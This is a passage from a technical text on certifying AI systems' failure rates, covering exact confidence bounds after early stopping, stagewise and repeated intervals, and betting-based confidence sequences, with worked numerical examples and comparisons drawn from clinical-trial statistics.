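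After a test stops early, the ordinary exact interval no longer has guaranteed coverage, so the evaluator needs an interval that accounts for the looks. An evaluator who cannot commit to a schedule needs a method that allows unlimited looks, which usually has less power than a group-sequential test when there turn out to be few looks. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulations with 20 planned looks, a group-sequential test had 86.1% power, compared with 72.3% for a method valid at any stopping time. When they monitored continuously, the method valid at any stopping time had more power.

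## Confidence intervals after a test has stopped early

An evaluator records 2,999 clean trials and then a failure on trial 3,000. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.158% if the plan was to run 3,000 trials whatever happened, and 0.100% if the plan was to stop at the first failure. The bounds differ, even though the data are the same, because an exact bound also depends on the other results the test could have produced, and the two plans allow different ones.

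### One record under two plans

With the number of trials fixed at 3,000, the results at least as favourable as the observed one are those with no failures or one. The bound is the rate at which these have a total probability of 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000}+3000\,p(1-p)^{2999}=0.05,\qquad p=0.158\%.$$

Under the other plan, every test ends with exactly one failure, so only its length is informative. The test lasts 3,000 trials or more if the first 2,999 are clean, so the bound solves

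$$(1-p)^{2999}=0.05,\qquad p=0.100\%.$$

If a system's failure rate is 0.12%, the chance of at most one failure in 3,000 trials is 12.6%, which is too high to rule that rate out under the first plan. The chance of no failures in 2,999 trials is only 2.7%, which is low enough to rule it out under the second plan.

Stopping at a chosen number of failures r is called inverse sampling, and the number of trials then follows a negative binomial distribution. The rth failure comes at trial n or later exactly when the first n − 1 trials contain at most r − 1 failures. The upper bound is therefore the ordinary exact bound for r − 1 failures in n − 1 trials. The lower bound is the same as for a fixed test with r failures in n trials.

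Reporting the stop-at-first-failure bound after a fixed-plan test is much more dangerous than the reverse. An evaluator who stops at the first failure but reports the fixed-plan bound gets a bound that is too low less than 1% of the time. If an evaluator instead runs a fixed 3,000 trials and uses the stop-at-first-failure bound, one failure gives a bound of 0.100%. A system with a true rate just above 0.100% will have at most one failure 20% of the time, and the reported bound will then be too low.

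### Why the observed proportion is biased

The observed proportion k/n is too high on average when failures end the test. *Bias correction and confidence intervals following sequential tests* (Lai, Su and Chuang, 2006) describes the same upward bias for any average taken when a running total first crosses a high threshold. For inverse sampling, which stops at the r-th failure, (r − 1)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability when r is at least 2.

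A test that stops early to certify a system has the opposite bias and tends to underestimate the failure rate. It stops when there happen to be few failures, so no later trials can correct the low estimate. Porcher and Desseaux (2012), in *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?*, give the same explanation for the downward bias of response rates in cancer trials that end early when few patients respond.

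The plan from the previous section has looks at 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 trials and certifies with at most 0, 1 and 2 failures respectively. If the true failure rate is 0.02%, the observed proportion under this plan averages 0.0153%, almost a quarter too low. At a true rate of 0.1%, the average is only slightly low, at 0.0989%, because few such systems stop early.

The bias is worse among systems that pass. At a true rate of 0.02%, their observed proportions average 0.0088%. Early stopping causes only part of this bias, because looking only at passing systems favors those that had fewer failures by chance. Under the fixed plan of 6,294 trials with two failures allowed, the average for passing systems is also below the true rate, at 0.0148%.

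Porcher and Desseaux recommend an unbiased estimate that averages the proportion of failures at the first look over all the ways of reaching the final result. This works because early stopping cannot bias the proportion at the first look. If the plan above stops at 6,000 trials with one failure, that failure must have occurred in the first 4,000, or the test would already have stopped. The unbiased estimate is therefore 1/4,000, or 0.025%, while the observed proportion is 0.017%. A simpler correction, which Inao and Yokota prefer for their own design, subtracts the bias that the plan would have if the observed proportion were the true rate. Here it gives 0.021%. After 4,000 trials without a failure, both estimates are still zero.

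### Ranking the possible results

In a fixed test, fewer failures are always better evidence of safety. When tests can end at different lengths, it's less obvious whether one failure in 6,000 trials is better or worse than none in 4,000. An exact interval requires an ordering, which ranks every possible final result from the most to the least favourable. The upper bound is then the rate $p_U$ at which

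$$P_{p_U}(\text{a result ranked at least as favourable as the observed one})=0.05.$$

This is the Clopper-Pearson method with a different list of results. *Confidence intervals for a binomial parameter following a multistage test* (Jennison and Turnbull, 1983) applies it to factory inspection plans and three-stage medical trials, and tabulates the limits.

The usual choice is the stagewise ordering, which *Design optimisation and post-trial analysis in group sequential stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* (2018) traces to Armitage in 1957. For certification, a system that passes at an earlier look ranks above one that passes later, and at the same look, fewer failures rank higher. Under the three-look plan, the order from the top is 0 failures in 4,000 trials, 1 in 6,000, 2 in 8,000, 3 in 8,000 and so on.

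Suppose the test stops at the second look with one failure. The only results at least as favourable are no failures in the first 4,000 trials, or one in the first 4,000 and none in the next 2,000:

$$(1-p)^{4000}+4000\,p(1-p)^{5999}=0.05.$$

The solution is 0.087%, where the two terms are 3.1% and 1.9%. The ordinary exact bound for one failure in 6,000 trials is lower, at 0.079%, because it leaves out systems that passed after 4,000 clean trials but would have had two or more failures in the next 2,000 if testing had continued.

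The table shows the bounds for the first four results. The mid-P column counts only half the probability of the observed result. The repeated bounds in the last column let the evaluator disregard the stopping rule.

| Final result | Observed proportion | Unadjusted bound | Stagewise exact | Stagewise mid-P | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 4,000 | 0 | 0.075% | 0.075% | 0.058% | 0.087% |
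| 1 in 6,000 | 0.017% | 0.079% | 0.087% | 0.082% | 0.091% |
| 2 in 8,000 | 0.025% | 0.079% | 0.091% | 0.089% | 0.091% |
| 3 in 8,000 | 0.038% | 0.097% | 0.102% | 0.098% | 0.102% |

If the true rate is just above 0.079%, the unadjusted bound is too low whenever the system passes. This happens 8.8% of the time, more than the permitted 5%. The unadjusted bound can also contradict the test's decision. After three failures in 8,000 trials, the plan does not certify the system, yet the bound is 0.097%, below the tolerated rate of 0.1%. The stagewise exact bound of 0.102% is consistent with the decision, but the mid-P bound is not.

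The stagewise bound keeps its 95% guarantee because a higher failure rate can only move a result down the ranking. Extra failures can delay or prevent a pass, but they cannot make it happen earlier.

If the evaluator also stops as soon as a third failure rules out a pass, the failing results rank below all the passes, and an earlier third failure ranks lower. A third failure on trial 3,000 then has a stagewise bound of 0.210%, which is the ordinary bound for two failures in 2,999 trials. The unadjusted bound, 0.258%, is higher than necessary here.

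### Other orderings

Another ordering ranks results by their observed failure proportions. For the three-look plan, it gives the same ranking as the stagewise ordering, but for other plans the two can differ sharply. Consider a plan that passes a system with at most one failure in 5,000 trials or at most four in 12,000, with a total false-certification probability of 4.4% at a failure rate of 0.1%. Suppose the test ends with two failures in 12,000 trials. The stagewise ordering ranks this result below one failure in 5,000, which would have passed at the first look, and gives an upper bound of 0.095%. Ordering by observed proportion ranks it above one failure in 5,000 and gives an upper bound of 0.061%.

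The lower figure seems more sensible, since 7,000 further trials with at most one more failure should count as evidence of a low failure rate. But Porcher and Desseaux left ranking by proportion out of their comparison of intervals because a higher failure rate does not always make a worse-ranked result more likely, so the accepted rates may not form a single interval. Ranking by proportion also requires the evaluator to know the remaining looks. Whether two failures in 12,000 trials outrank one in 5,000 affects the probability of a result at least as favourable, even for a test that has already stopped at 5,000. The stagewise bound depends only on the looks up to the one at which the test stopped, so the evaluator can still compute it without having fixed the later ones.

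Results can also be ranked by likelihood ratios, as Zhao, Yu and Feng (2015) do in *Statistical inference for extended or shortened phase II studies*. *Exact confidence limits for the probability of response in two-stage designs* (2018) ranks them by p-values, because ranking by the total number of responses leaves many results tied and can make the limits too cautious. The evaluator needs to choose a ranking before the test, because the coverage guarantee does not hold if they pick the lowest of several valid bounds afterwards.

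### Bounds that hold at every look

A stagewise bound is valid only if the test stopped according to its plan. If the system passes at 4,000 trials but the evaluator continues testing, the bound's ranking of outcomes no longer covers every outcome that could have occurred.

*Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) describes repeated confidence intervals as a way to handle early stopping. The intervals from all the planned looks simultaneously contain the true rate with at least the stated probability, so the evaluator can report the latest one whatever the reason for stopping. To calculate the interval at each look, the evaluator designs a group-sequential test for each candidate rate and keeps the rates that their tests do not reject at the current count.

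The repeated bounds in the table use the Pocock-type spending function. They exceed the stagewise bounds most at the first look, where the bound after 4,000 clean trials is 0.087% instead of 0.075%. By the last look, the two sets of bounds are equal. The repeated bounds still require a schedule of looks, unlike the confidence sequences in the next section.

### Coverage in simulations and calculations

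Ignoring the stopping rule affects coverage to varying degrees. *Design optimisation and post-trial analysis* cites a 1984 result in which an unadjusted 90% interval covered the true value only 84.6% of the time after a four-stage trial. Inao and Yokota simulated 10,000 trials per scenario and found that the unadjusted Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage always exceeded the nominal 95%. Their design stops at a fixed number of responders or non-responders, which is inverse sampling in both directions, and the unadjusted interval then always contains the exact interval for that design. The mid-P versions covered the true rate at least about 92% of the time.

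Porcher and Desseaux calculated the coverage of 90% intervals for two-stage cancer trials. The stagewise exact interval's coverage was always above 90%, often by two or three percentage points and by as much as eight in small trials. Mid-P coverage was between 89% and 92% in designs where the response rate to beat was 20% or more, so they prefer the mid-P interval. But their lowest response rate was 5%, far above the rates considered here. At these lower rates, a mid-P bound can miss the true rate 10% of the time.

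All these figures are averages over tests that stopped at different looks. Robertson, Burnett and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Adaptive Trial Designs II*, separated the results by look in 100,000 simulations of a two-stage trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness. The trial could stop early only if the extract appeared clearly better than a placebo, and 31% of the simulated trials stopped early.

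| Nominal 95% interval | Coverage in all trials | Coverage in trials that stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 94.5% | 90.7% |
| Stagewise | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Repeated | 97.3% | 99.5% |

On average, the repeated intervals were 17% wider than the unadjusted ones. Some methods instead guarantee coverage separately for each stopping point, but one of them produced intervals nearly three times as wide on average.

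For rare failures, a separate coverage guarantee for the tests that stop at a given look may be impossible. Under the three-look plan, a test can stop at the first look, after 4,000 trials, only if it has had zero failures. Every test that stops there therefore has the same upper bound of 0.075%, which is too low if the true rate is 0.08%. Only an interval that included every possible rate could guarantee 95% coverage among these tests. The stagewise guarantee still holds overall, because a system with a true rate of 0.08% stops at the first look only 4.1% of the time.

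### Should the evaluator's intentions matter?

The likelihood principle, which the previous section applied to certification, implies that the two evaluators with one failure in 3,000 trials have exactly the same evidence. As functions of p, the probabilities of their data are

$$3000\,p(1-p)^{2999}\quad\text{and}\quad p(1-p)^{2999}.$$

The factor of 3,000 counts the positions in which the failure could have occurred. It doesn't depend on p, so it cancels in any comparison between two rates. A Bayesian with a uniform prior gets an upper bound of 0.158% under either plan.

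Some Bayesian methods still depend on the test plan. Jeffreys' rule derives the prior from the information that the planned test would provide at each failure rate, so the bound is 0.130% for the fixed plan and 0.100% for the plan that stops at the first failure.

Frequentists reply that coverage describes a procedure, and that the two procedures differ in more than the evaluator's thoughts. If trial 1,500 had failed, one evaluator would have stopped and the other would have continued. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* applies the two views separately, calculating a posterior from the counts alone and then using the stopping rule to work out how often decisions based on that posterior would be wrong.

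This reply works only if a stopping rule exists. A security alert ended AISI's July runs, and nobody can say for certain what other events would have ended them, or when. An exact interval for those runs therefore has to assume a rule. If the number of runs was fixed at 122, the one-sided upper bound on the failure rate is 13.5%. If the rule was to stop at the tenth failure, and that failure came on the last run, the bound is 12.6%. The likelihood is the same under both rules, which gives likelihood-based methods an advantage when the rule is unknown.

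### What a reader needs to recompute the interval

For a stagewise bound, the report must give the total failures and trials, the number of trials at each look up to the stopping point, and the failure counts that would have ended the test at each look, whether in a pass or a rejection. For example, "one failure in 6,000 trials, after a look at 4,000 trials where zero failures would have certified the system" is enough to compute the 0.087% bound. Other orderings also require the later looks and their limits. For repeated intervals, readers also need the spending function and the planned maximum number of trials.

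The report also has to state the ordering, the confidence level, whether the interval is one-sided, and whether it uses a mid-P correction. Robertson and colleagues recommend naming one primary interval in advance and presenting any others as supplementary. The report should explain any departure from the schedule of looks.

Few researchers adjust their intervals for early stopping. Robertson and colleagues cite a review of two-stage, single-group trials in which only 2% of 425 articles did so. Kirk and Fay (2014) provide a free R package, binseqtest, that calculates exact intervals for such designs, in *An Introduction to Practical Sequential Inferences via Single-Arm Binary Response Studies*. *The SEQTEST Procedure*, from SAS, describes software that also calculates confidence limits for a chosen ordering, but the software ranks results by the standardised Z statistic, whose normal approximation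 is unreliable when failures are rare.

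## Confidence sequences: intervals valid at every stopping time

The intervals in the previous section all depend on a schedule or a stopping rule, and nobody knows which rule governed AISI's July runs, which ended with a security alert. A confidence sequence needs neither and gives an interval after every trial. With a probability of at least 95%, all of these intervals contain the true failure rate. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) prove in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that this is equivalent to 95% coverage at every stopping time, and even at moments chosen with hindsight. The evaluator can therefore check the results after each trial, stop for any reason or continue after a planned end, but the intervals are wider.

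### A bet against the tolerated rate

The construction starts from a test, which is easiest to describe as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate p is at least p0. The gambler chooses a lower rate q and multiplies the money after each trial by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at rate q divided by its probability at p0. The multiplier is q/p0 after a failure and (1 − q)/(1 − p0) after a clean trial. After k failures in n trials, the gambler's wealth is

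$$W_n=\left(\frac{q}{p_0}\right)^k\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}.$$

With p0 = 0.1% and q = 0.05%, a failure halves the money and a clean trial adds about 0.05% to it. If the true rate is p, the expected multiplier for one trial is

$$p\,\frac{q}{p_0}+(1-p)\frac{1-q}{1-p_0}=1-c\,(p-p_0),\qquad c=\frac{1-q}{1-p_0}-\frac{q}{p_0}.$$

The constant c is positive because q is below p0. The expected multiplier is exactly 1 if p equals p0 and below 1 if p is higher, so expected wealth cannot grow while the hypothesis is true. Choosing when to quit doesn't help the gambler, because quitting is the same as betting nothing from then on. The gambler's wealth is an e-process, which means that its expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

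Now suppose the gambler quits as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The expected final wealth is at most 1, and wealth is never negative, so 20 times the probability of reaching 20 is also at most 1. That probability is therefore at most 5%. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which holds for any error level α:

$$P(W_n\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some }n)\le\alpha.$$

Ryu and Bhatt (2024), in *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies*, describe it as the basis of most, if not all, methods for constructing confidence sequences. It lets the evaluator certify the system as soon as the wealth reaches 20. This threshold stays the same however often the evaluator checks the results, so error spending is unnecessary.

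Ville's inequality can be very conservative when wealth moves in large jumps, because overshooting 20 makes the actual error rate lower than the permitted 5%. There is little overshoot when failures are rare. A trial without a failure raises the wealth by at most about 0.1%, so the wealth is almost exactly 20 when the test ends. Given unlimited trials, a system with a failure rate of exactly p0 passes almost exactly 5% of the time.

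### What each bet buys

The choice of q doesn't affect the error guarantee, but it greatly affects the length of the test. The table compares four bets for p0 = 0.1%. The last two columns give the chance of certifying a system within 10,000 trials.

| Bet | Clean trials needed | Extra trials after a failure | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.02% | Chance of passing at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
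| No failures at all (q = 0) | 2,995 | cannot recover | 55% | 22% |
| q = 0.02% | 3,743 | 2,012 | 90% | 39% |
| q = 0.05% | 5,987 | 1,386 | 76% | 21% |
| Uniform mixture of rates below 0.1% | 4,512 | about 2,340 for the first, 2,000 for the second | 78% | 24% |

The bet on no failures needs 2,995 clean trials, the same number as the fixed zero-failure plan. A single failure reduces the gambler's wealth to zero, so the gambler can never certify the system after that. This bet suits an evaluator who believes the system practically never fails.

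With a bet on half the tolerated rate, each failure only halves the wealth, and 1,386 more clean trials restore it. But each clean trial adds less wealth, because a system with half the tolerated rate would also fail sometimes. The test therefore takes twice as long when there are no failures. The bet on 0.02% lies between these two and does best within 10,000 trials.

For the uniform mixture, the gambler spreads the initial money evenly over all rates below p0 and lets each share grow or shrink on its own. No share can grow in expectation if p is at least p0, so the total can't either. After n clean trials the wealth is

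$$W_n=\frac{1}{p_0}\int_0^{p_0}\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p_0}\right)^n dq=\frac{(1-p_0)^{-n}-(1-p_0)}{p_0(n+1)},$$

which first exceeds 20 at n = 4,512.

The advantage of the mixture appears in long tests. For small rates, a bet on a single rate q grows in the long run only if

$$\frac{p}{p_0}<\frac{1-r}{\ln(1/r)},\qquad r=\frac{q}{p_0}.$$

The bet on 0.02% therefore makes money only if the true rate is below about 0.050%, and the bet on 0.05% only if it is below 0.072%. The mixture eventually makes money at any true rate below 0.1%, because some of its money is on rates close to the true one. The test may be very long, though. If a system's true rate is 0.05%, even the best single bet, which is the one on 0.05%, takes about 19,500 trials on average to certify it.

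Sokolova and Sokolov found a similar sensitivity in simulated clinical trials comparing a treatment with a control. They varied the fraction of wealth that the gambler risked on each pair of patients. The best fraction, 0.31, gave a power of 72%, while 0.10 gave 12% and 0.50 gave 59%. The false-positive rate stayed below the permitted 2.5% throughout.

### Wald's test and Robbins's mixtures

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, combines a bet on a single rate with a lower limit on the wealth, at which the evaluator stops without passing the system. Suppose the evaluator bets on q = 0.02% and stops when the wealth falls to 0.1. If the true rate is 0.02%, the reciprocal of the wealth is also a fair bet, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. The system therefore passes at least 90% of the time.

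This evaluator gives up if the second failure comes within about the first 1,150 trials, or the third within about 3,160. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same two error probabilities has a shorter average length than Wald's at either of the two rates. The result doesn't extend to rates in between, where Wald's test can run for a very long time.

Herbert Robbins and colleagues developed the mixtures in the late 1960s and used them to construct confidence sequences. *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio* (Orabona and Jun, 2022) traces the link between betting and probability to Jean Ville's 1939 doctoral thesis, which had little influence on statistics. In 1974 Robbins and David Siegmund explicitly connected betting schemes with Wald's test. The idea then flourished in information theory, because a method that predicts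 a sequence well can also compress it or bet on it, but statisticians mostly neglected it for decades.

### From one bet to an interval

To get an interval, the gambler plays a separate game against every candidate rate p, using the same trials in each. The confidence sequence consists of the candidates against which the gambler's wealth is still below 20. It misses the true rate only if the wealth in the game against that rate reaches 20, and the probability that this ever happens is at most 5%. Coverage depends only on that one game, so the evaluator needs no correction for testing many candidates.

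A convenient choice is to spread the money according to a beta distribution with parameters a and b, in the same way in every game. The wealth against candidate p is then

$$W_n(p)=\frac{B(a+k,\;b+n-k)}{B(a,b)}\cdot\frac{1}{p^k(1-p)^{n-k}},$$

where B is the beta function. With a = b = 1 the money is spread evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, and the formula becomes very simple. The interval then contains every rate p at which the binomial probability of the observed count is more than 0.05/(n + 1).

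For 10 failures in AISI's 122 July runs, the confidence sequence gives an interval of 2.3% to 19.2%, compared with 4.0% to 14.6% for the exact interval. The wider interval is valid regardless of why the runs stopped when they did, but it doesn't solve the other problems with that count, such as the differences between models.

Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, describe the same intervals in terms of likelihood. A candidate rate stays in the 95% interval if the probability of the data under that rate is at least 5% of their average probability over the prior. Any prior that gives weight to every rate is valid, provided the evaluator chooses it before the test. The intervals depend on the data only through the likelihood, so they satisfy the likelihood principle, and they have guaranteed coverage. In the earlier example of one failure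 in 3,000 trials, the exact upper bound was 0.158% or 0.100%, depending on the plan. A beta prior with parameters 1 and 5,000, whose mean is about 0.02%, gives an upper bound of 0.209% under both plans.

The prior strongly affects the width when failures are rare. The table gives the upper ends of 95% intervals after tests with no failures. The exact bound is one-sided and valid only at a single planned look.

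| Clean trials | Exact bound | Sequence with Beta(1, 5,000) | Sequence with uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.32% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.041% | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.0060% | 0.015% |

The uniform prior does badly because it puts only a thousandth of its probability on rates below 0.1%. With this prior, an evaluator needs about 12,400 clean trials to certify a system against p0 = 0.1%, four times as many as in the fixed plan. A Beta(1, 5,000) prior reduces the number to 3,528. An evaluator who expects rare failures should therefore check the software's default prior before using it.

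Inverting Wald's test with the same q in every game gives an upper bound of about q + 3/n after n clean trials, so the bound can never fall below q, however long the test. Howard and colleagues describe the general weakness that intervals from a single alternative don't shrink to zero width. Mixtures correct it. In one of their examples, a mixture interval stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary normal interval while the number of observations grows 100,000-fold.

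### Bets that change during the test

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, let the gambler change the bet from trial to trial. In their method, the wealth against a candidate mean m is

$$K_n(m)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i\,(X_i-m)\bigr),$$

where $X_i$ is the result of trial i and $\lambda_i$ is the bet. The gambler must choose $\lambda_i$ before seeing $X_i$, using only earlier results, and must keep it between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m so that the wealth cannot become negative.

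If X is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this is the likelihood ratio again, with q = m + λm(1 − m). A λ of about −0.5 bets that the failure rate is half the candidate rate, and the most negative λ allowed bets that there are no failures. The formula also works when X takes any value between 0 and 1, so an evaluator can score each response for severity and bound the average score with the same guarantee and no further assumption about the distribution of scores.

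Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest a formula that increases the bet when results vary little, with a cap so that the gambler never risks more than half or three quarters of the wealth on one trial. In a clean test the formula always hits the cap. The method is then a bet that the true rate is half the candidate rate (with the lower cap) or a quarter of it (with the higher cap), which would certify a system against 0.1% after 5,987 or 3,992 clean trials. Their two-sided version divides the wealth between bets on higher and lower rates. If the division is equal, the wealth bet on lower rates has to grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold, and the required trials rise to 7,373 and 4,916.

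Orabona and Jun object that such formulas are heuristics. They prefer strategies with a regret guarantee, which limits how far the gambler can fall behind the best constant bet chosen with hindsight. For 0-or-1 results, the uniform beta mixture is one such strategy, because after n trials it has at least 1/(n + 1) of the money that the best constant bet would have made. Ryu and Bhatt show that Orabona and Jun's strategy takes a similarly simple form for such results, so each update takes the same small amount of computation throughout the test.

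We can also view the beta mixture as a bet that changes after each trial. Before the next trial, the gambler bets on the rate (a + k)/(a + b + n), which starts at the prior mean and moves towards the observed proportion k/n. Betting on k/n alone would be a mistake with rare failures, because k/n is zero until the first failure. The gambler would bet everything on no failures and lose it all when one occurred.

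### Comparison with repeated Clopper-Pearson intervals

If a Clopper-Pearson interval is computed after every trial at a fixed confidence level, then for some true probabilities at least one interval in an unlimited series is certain to miss the true value. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show this in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, which studies programs that run simulations until they can estimate precisely enough how likely a system is to reach a goal. Most earlier algorithms for this task reused the full error allowance at every check, which invalidated their proofs of correctness.

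One valid fix is to divide the 5% error allowance among the checks. Kueffner and colleagues tested two versions of the Clopper-Pearson method that do this. One doubles the number of samples between checks and halves the allowance each time. The other checks after every sample, with an allowance proportional to 1/i² at check i. They compared both with the uniform beta mixture and other methods on a set of standard models, scoring each method by how many samples it needed relative to the best method on each model. The average scores were 1.5 for the beta mixture, 1.6 for the version with doubling gaps, 2.1 for the version that checks after every sample, and 50 for the older algorithm they used as a baseline.

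They also compared the methods with a Clopper-Pearson interval that used the whole error allowance at a single time. When all outcomes were almost equally likely, the methods valid at all times lost surprisingly little precision. One of their methods was sometimes more precise than the Clopper-Pearson interval, because it estimated the final quantity directly instead of combining estimates of separate probabilities.

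Neither experiment involved rare events, where the prior and the timing of checks matter much more. For p0 = 0.1%, the Clopper-Pearson method with the 1/i² allowance would need about 23,600 clean trials, nearly twice as many as the uniform beta mixture and almost seven times as many as Beta(1, 5,000). But if the first of the doubling checks comes at 4,000 trials, its allowance is 2.5%, and a clean system passes at that check with an upper bound of 0.092%. A well-timed first check can therefore make even this crude method competitive, but the evaluator is then relying on a schedule again.

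### What the guarantee assumes

These methods don't require fully independent trials. The proof that a confidence sequence covers p requires only that the conditional failure probability, which is the probability that the next trial fails given the results of all earlier ones, equal p before every trial. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that the gambler's bets against a rate are all fair if and only if the conditional failure probability always equals that rate.

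An evaluator may choose the topic of the next prompt based on earlier responses, provided the chance of failure is the same for every topic. The guarantee no longer holds if one result changes the probability that the next response fails. For example, after one response to a prompt fails, another response to the same prompt is usually more likely to fail than a response to a new prompt.

The false-certification guarantee requires only that the conditional probability of failure be at least p0 before every trial, because wealth then cannot grow in expectation. It therefore holds even if that probability varies and is sometimes much higher than p0.

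Evaluators may use any information to decide when to stop, but not to decide which trials count. If someone sees a long agent run going wrong and removes it before it is scored, the remaining trials have a lower failure probability than the system. A fixed list of runs prevents this, as it does in a group-sequential test, but with a confidence sequence the evaluator must also score the runs in the listed order.

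Sokolova and Sokolov recommend that the test plan state what information is available at each look and which decisions may depend on it. They also point out that e-processes allow evidence to accumulate across separate tests of the same hypothesis. If one test ends with a wealth of 5, a second test can start from there and certify the system once it has multiplied that wealth by 4. This is valid even if the first result was the reason for running the second test. A new model version or a different set of prompts changes the hypothesis, so it requires a new start.

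### When the failure rate drifts

If a provider updates the model during a test, or the stream of prompts changes, there is no single failure probability p for an interval to cover. The confidence sequences of Howard and colleagues instead cover the running average of each trial's failure probability, conditional on the earlier trials. The trials don't have to be independent or share a failure rate.

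The certification bets have the same property if q stays fixed. Let $p_i$ be the conditional failure probability of trial i. Multiplying the expected multipliers of the first n trials gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-c\,(p_i-p_0)\bigr)\le\bigl(1-c\,(\bar p_n-p_0)\bigr)^n,$$

where $\bar p_n$ is the average of the $p_i$. The inequality holds because numbers with a given sum have the largest product when they are all equal. If the average is at least p0, the right-hand side is at most 1. The wealth is then no greater than that of a gambler making fair bets, and Ville's inequality applies. With at least 95% probability, the evaluator will therefore never certify the system at a moment when its average rate so far is p0 or higher. The uniform mixture of rates below p0 inherits this guarantee, but a gambler who changes q during the test may lose it by betting more heavily in periods when the rate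 is low.

A user may care about the current failure rate rather than the average. Suppose the failure rate is 0.3% for the first 1,000 trials, and an update then reduces it to 0.02%. The average falls to 0.1% after 3,500 trials, and from then on a certificate could be correct even though the first version failed at three times the allowed rate. If the versions came in the opposite order, the average would stay below 0.1% for some time after the update made the system unacceptable. An evaluator who wants to certify the current version has to start a new bet at each update and use only the trials that follow.

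A confidence sequence can also reveal drift. If the rate is constant, then with a probability of at least 95%, all the intervals contain it and therefore overlap. Two intervals that don't overlap are evidence that the rate has changed or that some other assumption is wrong. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas allow the evaluator to report the intersection of all intervals so far, which is often narrower than the latest one. Pace and Salvan advise against this because the intersection can be empty.

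### The three tools on one problem

Suppose the tolerated rate is 0.1%, the permitted probability of false certification is 5%, and the system's true failure rate is 0.02%. The table compares a fixed plan, a group-sequential plan with three looks, and two bets. Two of the three bet-based plans stop when a third failure would be needed to pass, and one continues without limit.

| Plan | Trials needed with 0 / 1 / 2 failures | Chance of passing | Average trials | Fixed in advance |
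|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact interval | 6,294 in every case | 87% | 6,294 | number of trials |
| Group-sequential test | 3,660 / 5,490 / 7,320 | 85% | 5,113 | looks and failure limits |
| Bet on 0.02%, at most 7,766 trials | 3,743 / 5,755 / 7,766 | 83% | 5,387 | q |
| Beta(1, 5,000) sequence, at most 8,499 trials | 3,528 / 6,220 / 8,499 | 81% | 5,580 | prior |
| Bet on 0.02%, no maximum | as above, then 2,012 more per failure | 100% | 6,262 | q |

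The evaluator may look after every trial, but the bet on 0.02% can certify a system only at certain points, such as 3,743 trials with no failures or 5,755 with one. It therefore works much like a group-sequential test with slightly later looks. It takes 5% more trials on average than the group-sequential plan and passes the system slightly less often. A system at exactly the tolerated rate passes 4.2% of the time within 7,766 trials, which uses most of the permitted error. The rest allows for false passes if the test continues.

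The maximum of 7,766 trials is set by the budget, not the statistical plan. If the third failure occurs just before that point, the gambler has a wealth of 4 and can certify the system after another 2,012 trials without a failure. An evaluator with a group-sequential plan cannot continue testing after the last look, because the plan has already used its whole error allowance. Without a maximum, the gambler always eventually certifies a system with a failure rate of 0.02%, and needs about as many trials on average as the fixed plan.

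The beta mixture is slightly less efficient than the single bet, but after every trial it gives an upper bound that the reader can compare with any tolerated rate. The loss of efficiency is clearest in the width of the intervals. After one failure in 6,000 trials, the upper bound is 0.104%, compared with 0.087% for the stagewise interval and 0.091% for the repeated interval under the group-sequential plan with looks at 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 trials. After two failures in 8,000, it is 0.106%, compared with 0.091% for both of the others.

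### The case for planned looks

If the evaluator knows in advance when they will look at the data, a method that also protects against looks at all other times wastes some of its error allowance. Sokolova and Sokolov therefore recommend group-sequential designs when the schedule is fixed and power matters most. In their simulated trials with five looks, the group-sequential test had 87% power and the betting test had 69%. The gap depended strongly on effect size. It was two percentage points for a large effect on a rare outcome and reached 28 for a small effect on a more common one.

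The gap is much smaller in the certification example because wealth rises gradually when failures are rare. In the clinical simulation, a favourable pair of patients multiplied the wealth by 1.31, and the investigators looked only every 40 pairs. The wealth could therefore overshoot its limit, or cross it and fall back between looks. With five looks, the betting test had an error rate of only 0.8%, below the permitted 2.5%.

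Supporters of confidence sequences reply that real schedules change. When Sokolova and Sokolov timed the five looks at random, the betting test kept its 68% power with the same limit, while the group-sequential test had to be recalibrated for each schedule to keep its 87%. Under continuous monitoring, the betting test had 75% power and the group-sequential test had 10%, but this is weak evidence for the betting test. The group-sequential test used O'Brien-Fleming limits, which are a poor choice for continuous monitoring, and its calibration had evidently failed, since its error rate was 4.3% instead of the intended 2.5%.

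An evaluator can run both methods on the same trials, using the group-sequential plan to decide the result and the e-process as a record that stays valid if the schedule isn't followed. The evaluator must name the deciding method in advance, because the false-certification probability could approach 10% if a pass under either method were enough. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulations with 20 looks, only 0.2% of trials with a real effect reached the e-process limit alone, so accepting either result would have added almost no power.

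## Several responses per prompt: dependence and the choice of target rate

If an evaluator collects 30 responses to each of 100 prompts and none of the 3,000 responses fails, the exact 95% upper bound for 3,000 trials is 0.10%. That bound is correct for the average failure rate over those 100 prompts. The bound for the average over all the prompts the evaluator could have drawn is 2.95%, because the sample may have missed a few prompts that always fail.

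### Four target rates

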